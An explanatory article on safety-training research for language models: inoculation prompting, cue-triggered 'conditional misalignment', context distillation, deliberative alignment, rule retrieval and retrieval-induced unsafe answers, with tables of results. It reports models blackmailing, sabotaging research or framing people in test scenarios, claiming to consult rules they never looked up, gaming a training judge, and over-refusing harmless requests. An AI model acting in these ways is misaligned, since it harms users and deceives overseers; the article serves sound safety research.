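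The method matters for safety mainly because of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Plausibly, the models treated the insecure code as evidence about what sort of assistant they were supposed to be.

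Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example of insecure code. When tested without that prompt, the model very rarely gave misaligned answers, but it still wrote insecure code. The same sentence also reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on examples of cheating at tasks, and even the some broad misalignment caused by training on answers that merely expressed odd tastes in art and music. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation prompt lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% across three models with 6.9 billion weights each.

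Anthropic has used the method in training Claude. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the company found that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning.

Inoculation can stop a model from learning a fault without teaching it the correct behaviour. Wichers and colleagues reported that it reduced false agreement in a small model trained on arithmetic conversations, but the result depended on tiny changes in wording. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the arithmetic test to rule out shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely went on to correct the user's mistake. In a pharmacy, an assistant that stops agreeing that 6 grams of paracetamol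 is fine still needs to tell the customer the limit.

### Less to learn, or learned only in one place

Tan and colleagues explain inoculation by how strongly training pushes the weights to change. If the prompt asks for Spanish, the model already gives a Spanish answer high probability, so the Spanish adds little to the loss and training does little to make the model speak Spanish in general. The prompt doesn't ask for capitals, so they still add to the loss, and the weights change to make them more likely.

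To apply the formula to invented numbers, suppose 90% of the training answers flatter the user and the original model flatters 5% of the time. Ordinary training raises the model's rate to 90%. If an inoculation prompt already makes the original model flatter 80% of the time, training has only ten percentage points left to add. Even if that whole increase carries over when the prompt is removed (k = 1), the model flatters only 15% of the time. With a weaker prompt that produces flattery 20% of the time, the model ends at 75%.

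Several experiments support this account. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that brought out the unwanted trait more strongly before training tended to inoculate better, with correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four settings. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo prompt, worded almost like a successful one but with no mention of faulty code, did not prevent emergent misalignment.

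They also created new associations by teaching Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, using one of the two prompts. "You are Bob" inoculated against Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish did. "You are Alice" also had the expected effect, but a weaker one.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the prompt with an adapter, a set of LoRA weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. They froze this adapter, trained a second one on the mixed data with the first attached, and then removed the first. The loss started lower with the first adapter attached, as the explanation predicts. A random adapter of the same size and with no trained trait gave about the same result as ordinary training.

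Riché and Warncke (2026) examined seven inoculation set-ups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* and argue that part of the apparent benefit comes instead from the change of prompt between training and testing. Everything a model learns with a fixed prompt, wanted or not, can come to depend on that prompt, even if the prompt is arbitrary. In the formula, this dependence corresponds to a small k. If k were 0.5, a meaningless prompt that left the original model's flattery rate at 5% would still hold the trained model's rate to 47.5% when the prompt was removed, and a researcher could easily mistake that for successful inoculation.

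Riché and Warncke could not determine how much of the benefit arises this way, and the amount seems to vary widely between set-ups. Rephrasing the inoculation prompt from one example to the next, so that the model cannot tie its behaviour to one fixed wording, sometimes restored the wanted traits but often brought back the unwanted ones too.

Both explanations are probably partly right. If conditioning on the prompt were the whole explanation, the placebo should have helped against insecure code, but it didn't. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also found that real inoculation prompts worked better than placebos, and that some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during testing, which is hard to explain by a missing cue. The pressure account is incomplete too. Wichers and colleagues inoculated a pretrained Qwen model against cheating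 on coding problems, although none of their prompts made the original model cheat at all. According to the formula, those prompts should have left as much to learn as using no prompt.

The difference matters in deployment. If training changed little because there was little to learn, the model should behave much as it did before under most prompts. If the model learned the bad behaviour and associated it with features of the training prompt, a later prompt that shares those features could bring it back.

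### Bad behaviour that waits for a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested three common treatments for emergent misalignment and found such cues after all three. They call the result conditional misalignment, in which a model answers well on standard tests but badly when the input resembles its training data.

Dilution is the treatment most like ordinary practice, since bad examples that slip into a training set usually sit among many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with helpful, harmless conversations in various proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They then asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each with no system prompt and 100 times each with a system prompt telling the model to write its answer as a Python string. This format resembles the coding examples, but the prompt doesn't ask for anything bad.

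| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, coding format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The harmless conversations almost eliminated the misbehaviour that a standard test would catch, but they had far less effect when the cue was present. With the cue, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misbehaviour by less than three percentage points. The questions had nothing to do with programming, so this misbehaviour was not just bad code.

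Subject matter, like format, can act as a cue. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. It also replied normally to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its replies were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip instead.

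Training on good data after the bad data worked much better than mixing the two. After 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, GPT-4o's rate with the coding format fell from over 20% to 0.41%. That is still about ten times its rate without the format, but for many purposes the drop would matter more than the remaining difference.

An inoculated model can still give misaligned answers in response to prompts that are hard to predict. GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, did so under system prompts as harmless as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

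A second experiment mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the trained model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, four of the ten never gave that name and three did so at most 1% of the time, while inoculation failed outright in one. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to close to 100%, and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in many cases. The models had evidently tied the behaviour more to some of the prompt's words than to their meaning. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording triggered the behaviour. Rates also varied enormously between training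 runs, so these numbers are a poor guide to the effect of any other prompt.

### Fewer cues, at a price

In Anthropic's training, unlike in these experiments, the model learns from its own responses and reasons before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested both features on a smaller scale by training models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers.

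Under the exact inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the eight open questions 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers, and 11.6% after training on its own. Training on its own answers also stopped similar and opposite prompts from triggering misaligned answers. This is what the pressure explanation would predict, because the model wrote its training answers under the prompt, so the prompt already made them likely. It may also help explain why, as Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, general inoculation prompts work well in reinforcement learning while supervised fine-tuning needs quite specific ones. But when the experiment was repeated with two other models, the benefit appeared for DeepSeek-V3.1 and not for Qwen3-32B.

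Reasoning also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the exact inoculation prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training answers included the reasoning that led to them. It still fell to 6.3% when a model reasoned before writing the answers but its reasoning was deleted, leaving only empty markers. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the text of the reasoning, perhaps the format or the different answers that a reasoning model writes.

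Riché and colleagues remove the adapter after training, which takes away what the bad behaviour might depend on. They tested their models with prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. Ordinary inoculation left cues of all these kinds that could trigger the bad behaviour. In three set-ups the simplest adapter added none, and an automated search for harmful behaviour found none either, though Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence. The simplest adapter also kept less of the wanted behaviour than an inoculation prompt did. Two more elaborate versions kept more but brought back some of the cues. All three adapters require access to the weights during training, which a business using an ordinary fine-tuning service does not have.

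*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) offers a remedy that needs only data. It assumes that the developer has a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted behaviour without the unwanted behaviour, and uses them to teach the model to behave this way across different contexts. This substantially reduced the unwanted behaviour and preserved more of the wanted behaviour than ordinary inoculation did.

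### Teaching the context before fine-tuning

If ordinary words in the inoculation prompt become cues, a made-up word that nobody would type might be safer, but the model must first learn what it means, because a meaningless prompt doesn't inoculate. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to teach the model the meaning during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

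They added a new token to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, a pretrained NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights. They then trained it on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave in a quarantine mode, which the token names, and behave well otherwise. After general training in conversation, they fine-tuned the model to give dangerous financial, medical and sporting advice, using a system prompt that contained the token. They then tested it without the token. The first column of rates covers requests for advice like those in the training data, and the second averages six tests of broader misbehaviour.

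| Model and system prompt in testing | Dangerous advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| No midtraining, ordinary prompt | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Midtraining, ordinary prompt | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Midtraining, "sandbox mode" | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Midtraining, "simulation mode" | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Midtraining, "quarantine mode" | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Although none of the test prompts contained the new token, an ordinary English word with a related meaning undid much of the protection, and "quarantine" undid nearly all of it. The same three prompts had produced almost no misbehaviour before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice, so the words alone do not explain the misbehaviour afterwards.

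An ordinary inoculation prompt did better than midtraining on dangerous advice and about as well on the broader tests. Midtraining had one advantage when reinforcement learning rewarded only dangerous advice: its best version worked in every run, while ordinary inoculation failed in at least one. However, midtraining did not work consistently on a 30-billion-weight model from the same family, and increasing the documents from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens made the results worse.

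Researchers disagree about why inoculation works, and a control by O'Brien and colleagues offers some evidence. They midtrained other models on documents in which the special mode had nothing to do with safety, such as a mode in which the AI relates every question to baking. These documents reduced broader misalignment by 13 points on average, compared with 20 for the documents about unsafe behaviour. They reduced dangerous advice by 9 points, compared with 31. So a good part of the broader protection seems to come from simply having a distinct training context, as Riché and Warncke would expect, while protection against the specific fault depends much more on what the documents describe.

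### Testing under more than one prompt

A safety test measures behaviour only under the prompt it uses. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 800 independent attempts, its true rate of misaligned answers under that prompt is very probably below 0.4%. That result is not evidence about how the model behaves when a prompt puts it in a different context. Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o models would have done very well on such a test, yet they gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time with the coding format.

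Averaging over many users hides the problem in the same way. If one deployment in a hundred has a prompt that acts as a cue, and the model misbehaves in 22% of answers there and never elsewhere, the provider sees an overall rate of only 0.22%.

The business that deploys a model may well be the one that fine-tuned it. Developers train on data from their own field and then deploy in the same field, so the cues in the training data also appear in daily use. Suppose a pharmacy chain trains a model on its old customer chats, a few of which contain careless advice about doses. A general safety test has no pharmacy prompt, product names or questions about tablets, so it may not reveal the problem. Lyu and colleagues measured a similar gap between testing and deployment. Their Llama model trained with the safety prompt had an unsafe-response rate of 6.83% when tested on the plain template, but a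 developer who deployed it with that safety prompt would have got 18.08%.

A wider range of tests helps only if it includes the right contexts. Dubiński and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. A developer can't test every possible prompt, but one who knows the training data can start by testing with the deployed system prompt, with prompts that share the format and subject of the training examples, and with any inoculation prompt in its original, negated and reworded forms. Riché and colleagues' categories of test prompt would serve as a first list.

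A business that rents a model usually can't test it under the prompts the provider used in training, because it doesn't know what they were. It can test under its own system prompt, and it has reason to repeat the test whenever it edits that prompt, since even a harmless new sentence may share a few words with one used in training.

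## Keeping safety rules in the weights, in the prompt or in a document

A pharmacy chain with written rules on doses, referrals and forbidden advice can have a model trained to follow them, put them in the system prompt of every conversation, or keep them in a document that the model searches when it needs them. The wording can be identical in each place, but the cost and the likely failures differ. Developers can also move a policy from one place to another, and much recent research is about how to do that without losing the policy's effect or making the model refuse too much.

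### From the prompt into the weights

Context distillation moves a policy from the prompt into the weights. Askell, Bai and colleagues described it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). The method uses two copies of a model. The teacher receives the policy C and a request x, while the student receives only x. Training adjusts the student's weights θ to lower

L(θ) = KL(π(·|C, x) ‖ π_θ(·|x))

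averaged over many requests. The loss is zero when the student responds without the policy exactly as the teacher does with it.

Deleting a prompt removes the shift it causes in the log-odds of refusing. After perfect distillation, the student's log-odds include the same shift without the prompt, because it is now part of the trained term Δ. However, the loss covers only the requests used in training. The student also copies the teacher's mistakes, so if the teacher misinterprets a rule in the prompt, the student's weights will contain that error.

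This loss averages over the teacher's responses, so minimising it amounts to supervised fine-tuning on them. Swapping the two distributions gives KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|C, x)), which averages over the student's responses and heavily penalises those the teacher would almost never give. If the teacher complies with a harmful request 1% of the time and the student 50%, and the only alternative is refusing, the original loss is 0.64 and the swapped one is 1.61.

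Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, used the swapped loss at every token. They rewrote a risk profile from NIST, the US standards agency, as a system prompt, and had GPT-5.4 write requests that would violate it. They then scored each request by

s(x) = ℓ(y_S) − ℓ(y_T)

where y_S is the student's response, y_T is the teacher's, and ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the student gives to a response. A high score means the policy would change the model's behaviour a great deal. Training on the highest-scoring requests took 50 steps, or about 10 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion weights.

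The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. WildJailbreak and Fortress contain disguised harmful requests, and XSTest contains harmless questions that look dangerous.

| Where the policy went | Unsafe, WildJailbreak | Unsafe, Fortress | XSTest questions answered | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 62.3% | 61.0% | 94.4% | 53.4% |
| System prompt | 33.3% | 43.2% | 85.2% | 54.2% |
| Weights, supervised fine-tuning | 13.7% | 17.8% | 81.6% | 40.4% |
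| Weights, reinforcement learning | 13.2% | 16.4% | 82.0% | 52.4% |
| Weights, PolicyAlign | 12.4% | 15.4% | 88.8% | 54.2% |

PolicyAlign made models only slightly safer than ordinary supervised fine-tuning did, and the 14B model did marginally worse on WildJailbreak with PolicyAlign. Its main advantage was doing less damage to the models' other abilities. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the 7B model's maths accuracy by 13 points, probably because it trained the model on another model's answers. PolicyAlign trained the student model on its own responses, which fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that training on a model's own answers causes little erosion.

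The student also did much better than the original model with the policy in its prompt, which is surprising for a method that copies a teacher. The likely reason is that the teacher improved during training. Its weights followed a moving average of the student's, so it soon had part of the policy's effect in its weights as well as the policy in its input. The student also refused fewer harmless questions, perhaps because a policy in the prompt precedes every request, including harmless ones, while the training requests were all written to violate the policy.

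The choice of training requests mattered as much as the loss. When Wu and colleagues picked them at random, the unsafe-response rate on WildJailbreak was 25.9%, higher than with supervised fine-tuning. They tested only single-turn conversations and assumed the policy was clear enough for the teacher to apply.

The medical results are the most relevant to a pharmacy. Average harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 fell from 1.75 to 1.10 with a policy based on the American Medical Association's ethical principles. Accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 58.9% to 57.3%, compared with 46.0% after supervised fine-tuning.

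### Recalling a policy while reasoning

PolicyAlign trains a model to behave as a policy requires, but not to state the policy. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, trains a model to write out and apply the relevant rules before it answers. To create the training data, a reasoning model receives a request x and the rules for that kind of request, then writes its reasoning c and a response r. A reward model filters out poor examples. Developers then remove the rules from the remaining examples and train the model on them by lowering −log π_θ(c, r | x). They often add reinforcement learning afterwards.

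When the finished model answers,

π_θ(r | x) = ∑_c π_θ(c | x)·π_θ(r | x, c)

The sum is over all the reasoning the model might write. The rule is stored in the weights, but the model writes it into the context as part of its reasoning before it answers. A user who can see the reasoning can check which rule the model applied, but a rule the model recalls incorrectly would influence the answer as much as a real one.

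*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original results as fewer successful jailbreaks and fewer unjustified refusals. Better prompts had mostly reduced one while increasing the other.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) shows that a model trained this way can respond safely to a harmful request in one sample and unsafely in another. Pathmanathan and Huang applied the procedure to six students with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, using seven teachers. They then sampled eight responses to each harmful request. Many of the requests that had drawn an unsafe response in a single sample got a safe one more than half the time. For example, if each response to a request has a 30% chance of being unsafe, a user who gets one response faces that 30% risk, but the chance that most of eight responses are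 unsafe is under 6%.

The student's unsafe responses resembled what it would have written before the training. Its hidden state was closer to the earlier model's at the end of an unsafe response than at the end of a safe one. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore generated eight responses and picked the one whose hidden state was least similar to the earlier model's. This cut unsafe-response rates by 28 to 35% on three tests, compared with taking a single response. Scores fell by 7.6% on maths and 11.4% on general knowledge, a loss they describe as minimal, and every answer requires generating eight responses. Picking the response in which the model was most confident made safety considerably worse.

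The training still helped against deliberate attacks. When an attacker revised its request over several turns, training reduced its success rate from 68% to 18% against a 7B model and from 88% to 68% against a 1B model. A larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student, and the 14B student lost about half its general ability when trained with the smallest teacher. These students learned from other models' reasoning, whereas OpenAI's method can use a model as its own teacher, so the results are weaker evidence about the largest models.

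### Training on the reasons for a rule

Anthropic's experience suggests that the reasons given in training affect how far a rule carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the work behind the safety training mentioned earlier. Its main test places Claude in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things after different kinds of training.

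| Training examples | Amount | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that decline the harmful option | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with responses written under extra instructions | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

For the 3% result, the team generated responses with added system prompt instructions, such as to be honest and respect established rules, then removed the instructions before training. This is called context distillation. Claude declined the harmful option in both sets of 30 million tokens, but the method worked because the responses generated with the instructions were more likely to discuss why that option was wrong.

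Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Training on the advice data generalised better, even though the data contained only conversations in which a user had the problem and Claude had no action to take. The model trained on this data did best on a broader automated assessment. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document that Askell and colleagues call the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%.

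In another experiment, training on the constitution documents and stories mentioned earlier reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few of the documents resembled the test. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from questions and answers with the same content. Adding varied system prompts and descriptions of unused tools to ordinary safety training gave a smaller improvement. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and they warn that a score of zero on their tests does not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

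Their appendix also describes a counterpart to inoculation, in which they trained on well-behaved responses preceded by an instruction to stop at nothing. This reduced misbehaviour further. The formula for inoculation predicts this, because if the prompt raises the model's initial misbehaviour T(s) while the training data contains none, the gap T* − T(s) is more negative and training has more misbehaviour to remove.

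*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that first trained on documents explaining different specifications and then received the same alignment fine-tuning. They ended up with different values. In one demonstration, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, both models learned identical preferences about cheese, but the documents explained these preferences by pro-American values for one model and by affordability for the other. The first model went on to favour pro-American positions on policy questions, and the second came to prefer accessible products in art and fashion. The same examples can evidently fit more than one general rule, and a written explanation can determine which one a model learns.

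### From the weights into a document

If training on rules makes a model refuse too readily, one remedy is to move the rules out of the weights and into a document. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, wrote a document with 107 rules in 21 categories and gave the model a tool to search it. When a request looks risky, the model can write a query, read the closest rules (three by default) and decide whether they apply. It can also answer without searching.

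They first tried this without training. Inserting three retrieved rules into every prompt led models to match harmless requests to prohibitions that did not apply. Letting the model decide when to search gave a better balance of safety and helpfulness, but the prompts also differed in tone, which may explain some of the improvement. The prompt with inserted rules required the model to refuse violations, while the prompt with the search tool included instructions to be helpful and to analyse whether the request was really harmful.

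They then trained the models, first to imitate good examples of looking up rules and then with reinforcement learning. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B. STAR-1 is an existing training set in which a model reasons about written rules, similar to the data for deliberative alignment. The last column leaves out OR-Bench, for reasons explained below.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Safe responses to harmful requests | Over-refusal, five tests | Over-refusal, without OR-Bench |
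|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 68.9% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| One-sentence reminder | 84.2% | 12.7% | 5.7% |
| STAR-1 training | 91.2% | 18.9% | 10.0% |
| STAR-1 with harmless examples added | 84.7% | 15.2% | 6.5% |
| Search tool, no training | 96.6% | 22.7% | 10.5% |
| Search tool, imitation only | 97.2% | 15.0% | 7.8% |
| Search tool, imitation and reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 4.3% | 4.1% |

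XSTest includes a question about how to beat one's wife at checkers. The model trained on STAR-1 with harmless examples linked the question to its rules on harassment and refused to answer. The model with the search tool looked up the rules, found that they did not apply, and gave advice on controlling the centre of the board.

The results in the final row are impressive but overstate the improvement. Much of the training data for harmless requests came from OR-Bench, and over-refusal on that test fell from 43.8% to 5.2% during reinforcement learning. On the other four tests, the final model refused harmless requests somewhat more often than the untrained one. The judge that rewarded safe answers during training also scored the final tests, so the model may partly have learned what that judge accepts.

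It is also unclear how much of the improvement depends on looking rules up. Reinforcement learning made the models search too often, so Wang and colleagues tried a small penalty for searching on borderline harmless requests. Within 50 steps, Qwen3-4B stopped searching on those requests. It still refused only 5.5% of harmless requests, against 6.0% for the preferred method, and its safety score was almost the same (98.7% against 98.9%). The preferred method scored higher on reasoning, with 79.1 against 74.5. By the end of training, much of the model's behaviour on harmless requests seems to have come from its weights.

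The preferred method gives more weight to whichever choice about searching is rarer. It multiplies each response's contribution to the update by a factor proportional to √(n/N), where n is the number of sampled responses in the group and N is the number that made the same choice. If six of eight responses searched, the factors are about 0.85 for those six and 1.46 for the other two. The six responses then have about 1.7 times the combined influence of the other two, instead of 3 times, and neither choice is penalised in itself.

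Some models also claimed to have consulted the rules when they had not called the tool, and then based their answers on invented rules. Training gave such responses no reward. An operator can detect this by comparing the answer with the log of tool calls, but cannot use this check when a model misremembers a rule from its weights.

### Supplying a judgement instead of the rules

A developer who rents a model can add text about the particular request to the prompt, instead of a general policy. In *Safety Context Injection*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a separate model assess each request, block those it judged clearly unsafe and place a short risk report before each of the others. They tried both a small guard model, whose reports averaged 28 tokens, and an agent that gathered evidence with several tools, whose reports averaged 186 or 303 depending on the model behind it.

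They tested both against five families of deliberate attacks. In one family, attacks on the reasoning version of Qwen3 originally succeeded 82% of the time. The success rate fell to 20% with the guard model and 7% with the stronger agent. In a harder family that used several turns, it fell from 100% to 69% with the guard model and 54% with the stronger agent. These figures combine the effects of blocking requests and of the reports, and they count any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. The tests included no harmless requests, so they did not measure over-refusal.

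If a trusted source wrongly reports that a request is safe, that may be more dangerous than having no report. In one case, a user asked for identity theft methods, claiming an educational purpose, and the guard model labelled the request safe. The protected model praised the user's "ethically sound educational framework" and offered help. When the agent flagged the same request as suspicious, the protected model became cautious.

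### What each place costs and how it fails

| | Weights | System prompt | Searchable document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a rule | New training and tests | An edit, effective at once | An edit and a new index |
| Coverage | Requests like those in training, and sometimes others | Every request, but less reliably as rules accumulate | Only rules that the model searches for and finds |
| Cost per request | None, or the tokens of any reasoning | The whole policy | A search and a few rules, when needed |
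| Inspection | Tests of behaviour, and any visible reasoning | Reading the text | Reading the text and the search log |
| If the policy is missing | Old training still applies | The model relies on its weights | The model relies on its weights or invents a rule |

In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) found that requests to a 7B reasoning model used 2,082 tokens on average with the policies in the prompt and 633 after deliberative alignment. At GPT-6.1 Terra's price of $1 per million input tokens, the difference comes to about $1,450 per million requests, or $72 at the cached price. If new training and testing cost $10,000, moving the policies into the weights would pay for itself after about 7 million requests at the full price and 138 million at the cached price. A business that changes its rules every month may never reach 138 million requests before it has to retrain the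 model.

Training also produced a higher share of safe responses than the prompt for the 7B model (97.0% against 93.6%), but the prompt did better for a 1.5B model (87.5% against 84.5%). Storing rules in the weights becomes impractical when customers need different combinations. Ten optional policies allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, each of which would need its own model. *Compliance2LoRA* avoids this with a second network that generates a small set of additional weights for the selected policies. Turning a policy off reduced the model's reasoning about it, but in categories such as physical violence the responses stayed mostly safe because of the model's earlier training. This is reassuring for violence, but an outdated rule may also continue to affect responses after it is removed from the written policy.

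A missing policy matters less when the model's weights already contain its content. Wu, Liu and colleagues gave a model a company's advertising policy and measured how well it identified violations, using a score that balances missed violations against false alarms. Removing the section on exploitative advertisements lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.79. Removing the section on financial claims lowered it from 0.83 to 0.50, and a replacement that an AI drafted from web searches raised it only to 0.60. The financial section contained company-specific requirements that were not available from the weights or the public web.

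A simple formula describes the risk of relying on lookups. Let q be the chance that the model searches when it should and finds the right rule, a the chance that it then responds properly, and b the chance that it responds properly without the rule. The share of proper responses is

q·a + (1 − q)·b

Suppose lookups succeed 90% of the time (q = 0.9), and the model responds properly in 99% of those cases (a = 0.99). If it responds properly in 69% of cases when the lookup fails (b = 0.69), roughly the safety score of Qwen3-8B with no safety prompt, failed lookups lower the overall share of proper responses from 99% to 96%. If safety training has raised b to 0.97, the overall share is 98.8%. For the duty pharmacist's telephone number, however, b is close to zero whatever the training, so the number is safer in the system prompt.

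## What retrieved text does to a safety-tuned model

Most documents that a deployed model retrieves contain no rules. They are encyclopedia articles, product leaflets and news reports, which the software adds to make the model's answers more accurate. Several experiments have found that even a well-behaved model can become less safe when it retrieves documents from a respectable collection, although their results differ on how often this happens and why. None of these experiments depends on planted instructions or false documents, which are a separate problem.

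### Safe documents, unsafe answers

An and colleagues asked eleven models the same 5,592 harmful questions with and without five Wikipedia paragraphs. The instructions were nearly identical, except that they told the model to use only the paragraphs when it had them and only its own knowledge when it didn't. Eight of the models gave unsafe responses much more often with the paragraphs. The researchers then checked the paragraphs and found that, for 5.3% of the questions, at least one of the five contained a harmful answer.

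The table gives unsafe-response rates for six of the models. The last column is the average of the two columns before it, weighted 94.7% and 5.3% respectively.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Documents with a harmful answer | All questions, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
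| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

For Llama-3-8B the sum is

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

Safe documents therefore accompanied about 82% of its unsafe answers. If the company could filter out every harmful document, and the affected questions then drew unsafe answers as often as the rest, the rate of unsafe answers would fall only from 9.2% to 7.9%, still more than twenty times the rate without documents.

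Some of the rise may come from the judge mislabelling safe replies as harmful. Without documents, nearly every reply from Llama-3-8B was a refusal, which is easy to label. With documents, many replies discussed a dangerous subject, so false alarms were more likely. The definition of harm was also broad enough to include tailored financial advice and unauthorised legal advice, which An and colleagues accept might be appropriate in a system built on legal statutes. But the change was not confined to such cases, since Llama-3-8B was unsafe in 7 of the 16 categories of harm without documents and in all 16 with them.

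The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores do not show how often current assistants fail, but the differences between them are still informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed when documents were added. It also answered more harmless questions correctly than any other model (77.8%), so it was not staying safe by ignoring the documents. Gemma's low rate is misleading because, as noted earlier, it often failed to use the documents at all. Zephyr, which its developers built from a Mistral model without the usual safety training, was about as unsafe with documents as without them. This suggests that retrieval mainly weakens refusals, and so has little effect on a model that rarely refuses.

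An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe replies that came with safe documents and found that the model sometimes put a harmless fact to harmful use. One paragraph described how police attach GPS trackers to fleeing cars, and Llama-3-8B suggested such trackers to a driver who wanted to escape. The model also sometimes drew harmful content from its own knowledge. Most of the advice in that same reply appeared in none of the five paragraphs, although the model was told to use only those paragraphs and had refused the request without documents.

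Llama-3-8B usually answered only from the documents it was given. On harmless questions paired with five random paragraphs, it gave the right answer only 0.3% of the time, while Phi-3-Medium used what it had learned in training and got 28.8% right. An and colleagues suspect that relevant documents make a topic seem legitimate, and that once a model starts to answer, it also draws on its training knowledge in order to be helpful. In the earlier log-odds formula, the documents would make compliance a more likely continuation, shrink the trained term, or both.

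Retrieval had one protective effect. Prompts that the team had optimised to defeat Llama-3-8B's refusals mostly stopped working when the input also contained documents.

### Agents compared with models that cannot refuse

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied agents that decide for themselves whether to search, rather than models given a fixed set of paragraphs. They built agents on five small models, gave them access to Wikipedia or the open web, and compared them with the same models without retrieval. For four of the models, they also tested a version with the internal direction that produces refusals removed. Some agents had a safety prompt with instructions to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check the answer afterwards.

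The table shows refusal rates for some of the Wikipedia agents. The two bias tests consist of requests for stereotyped or discriminatory answers. XSTest supplied 200 plainly unsafe prompts, and SafeArena supplied 250 harmful tasks for web agents.

| Model and test | Original model | Refusals removed | With Wikipedia | With Wikipedia and safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, first bias test | 80% | 74% | 50% | 78% |
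| Gemma, first bias test | 96% | 75% | 52% | 63% |
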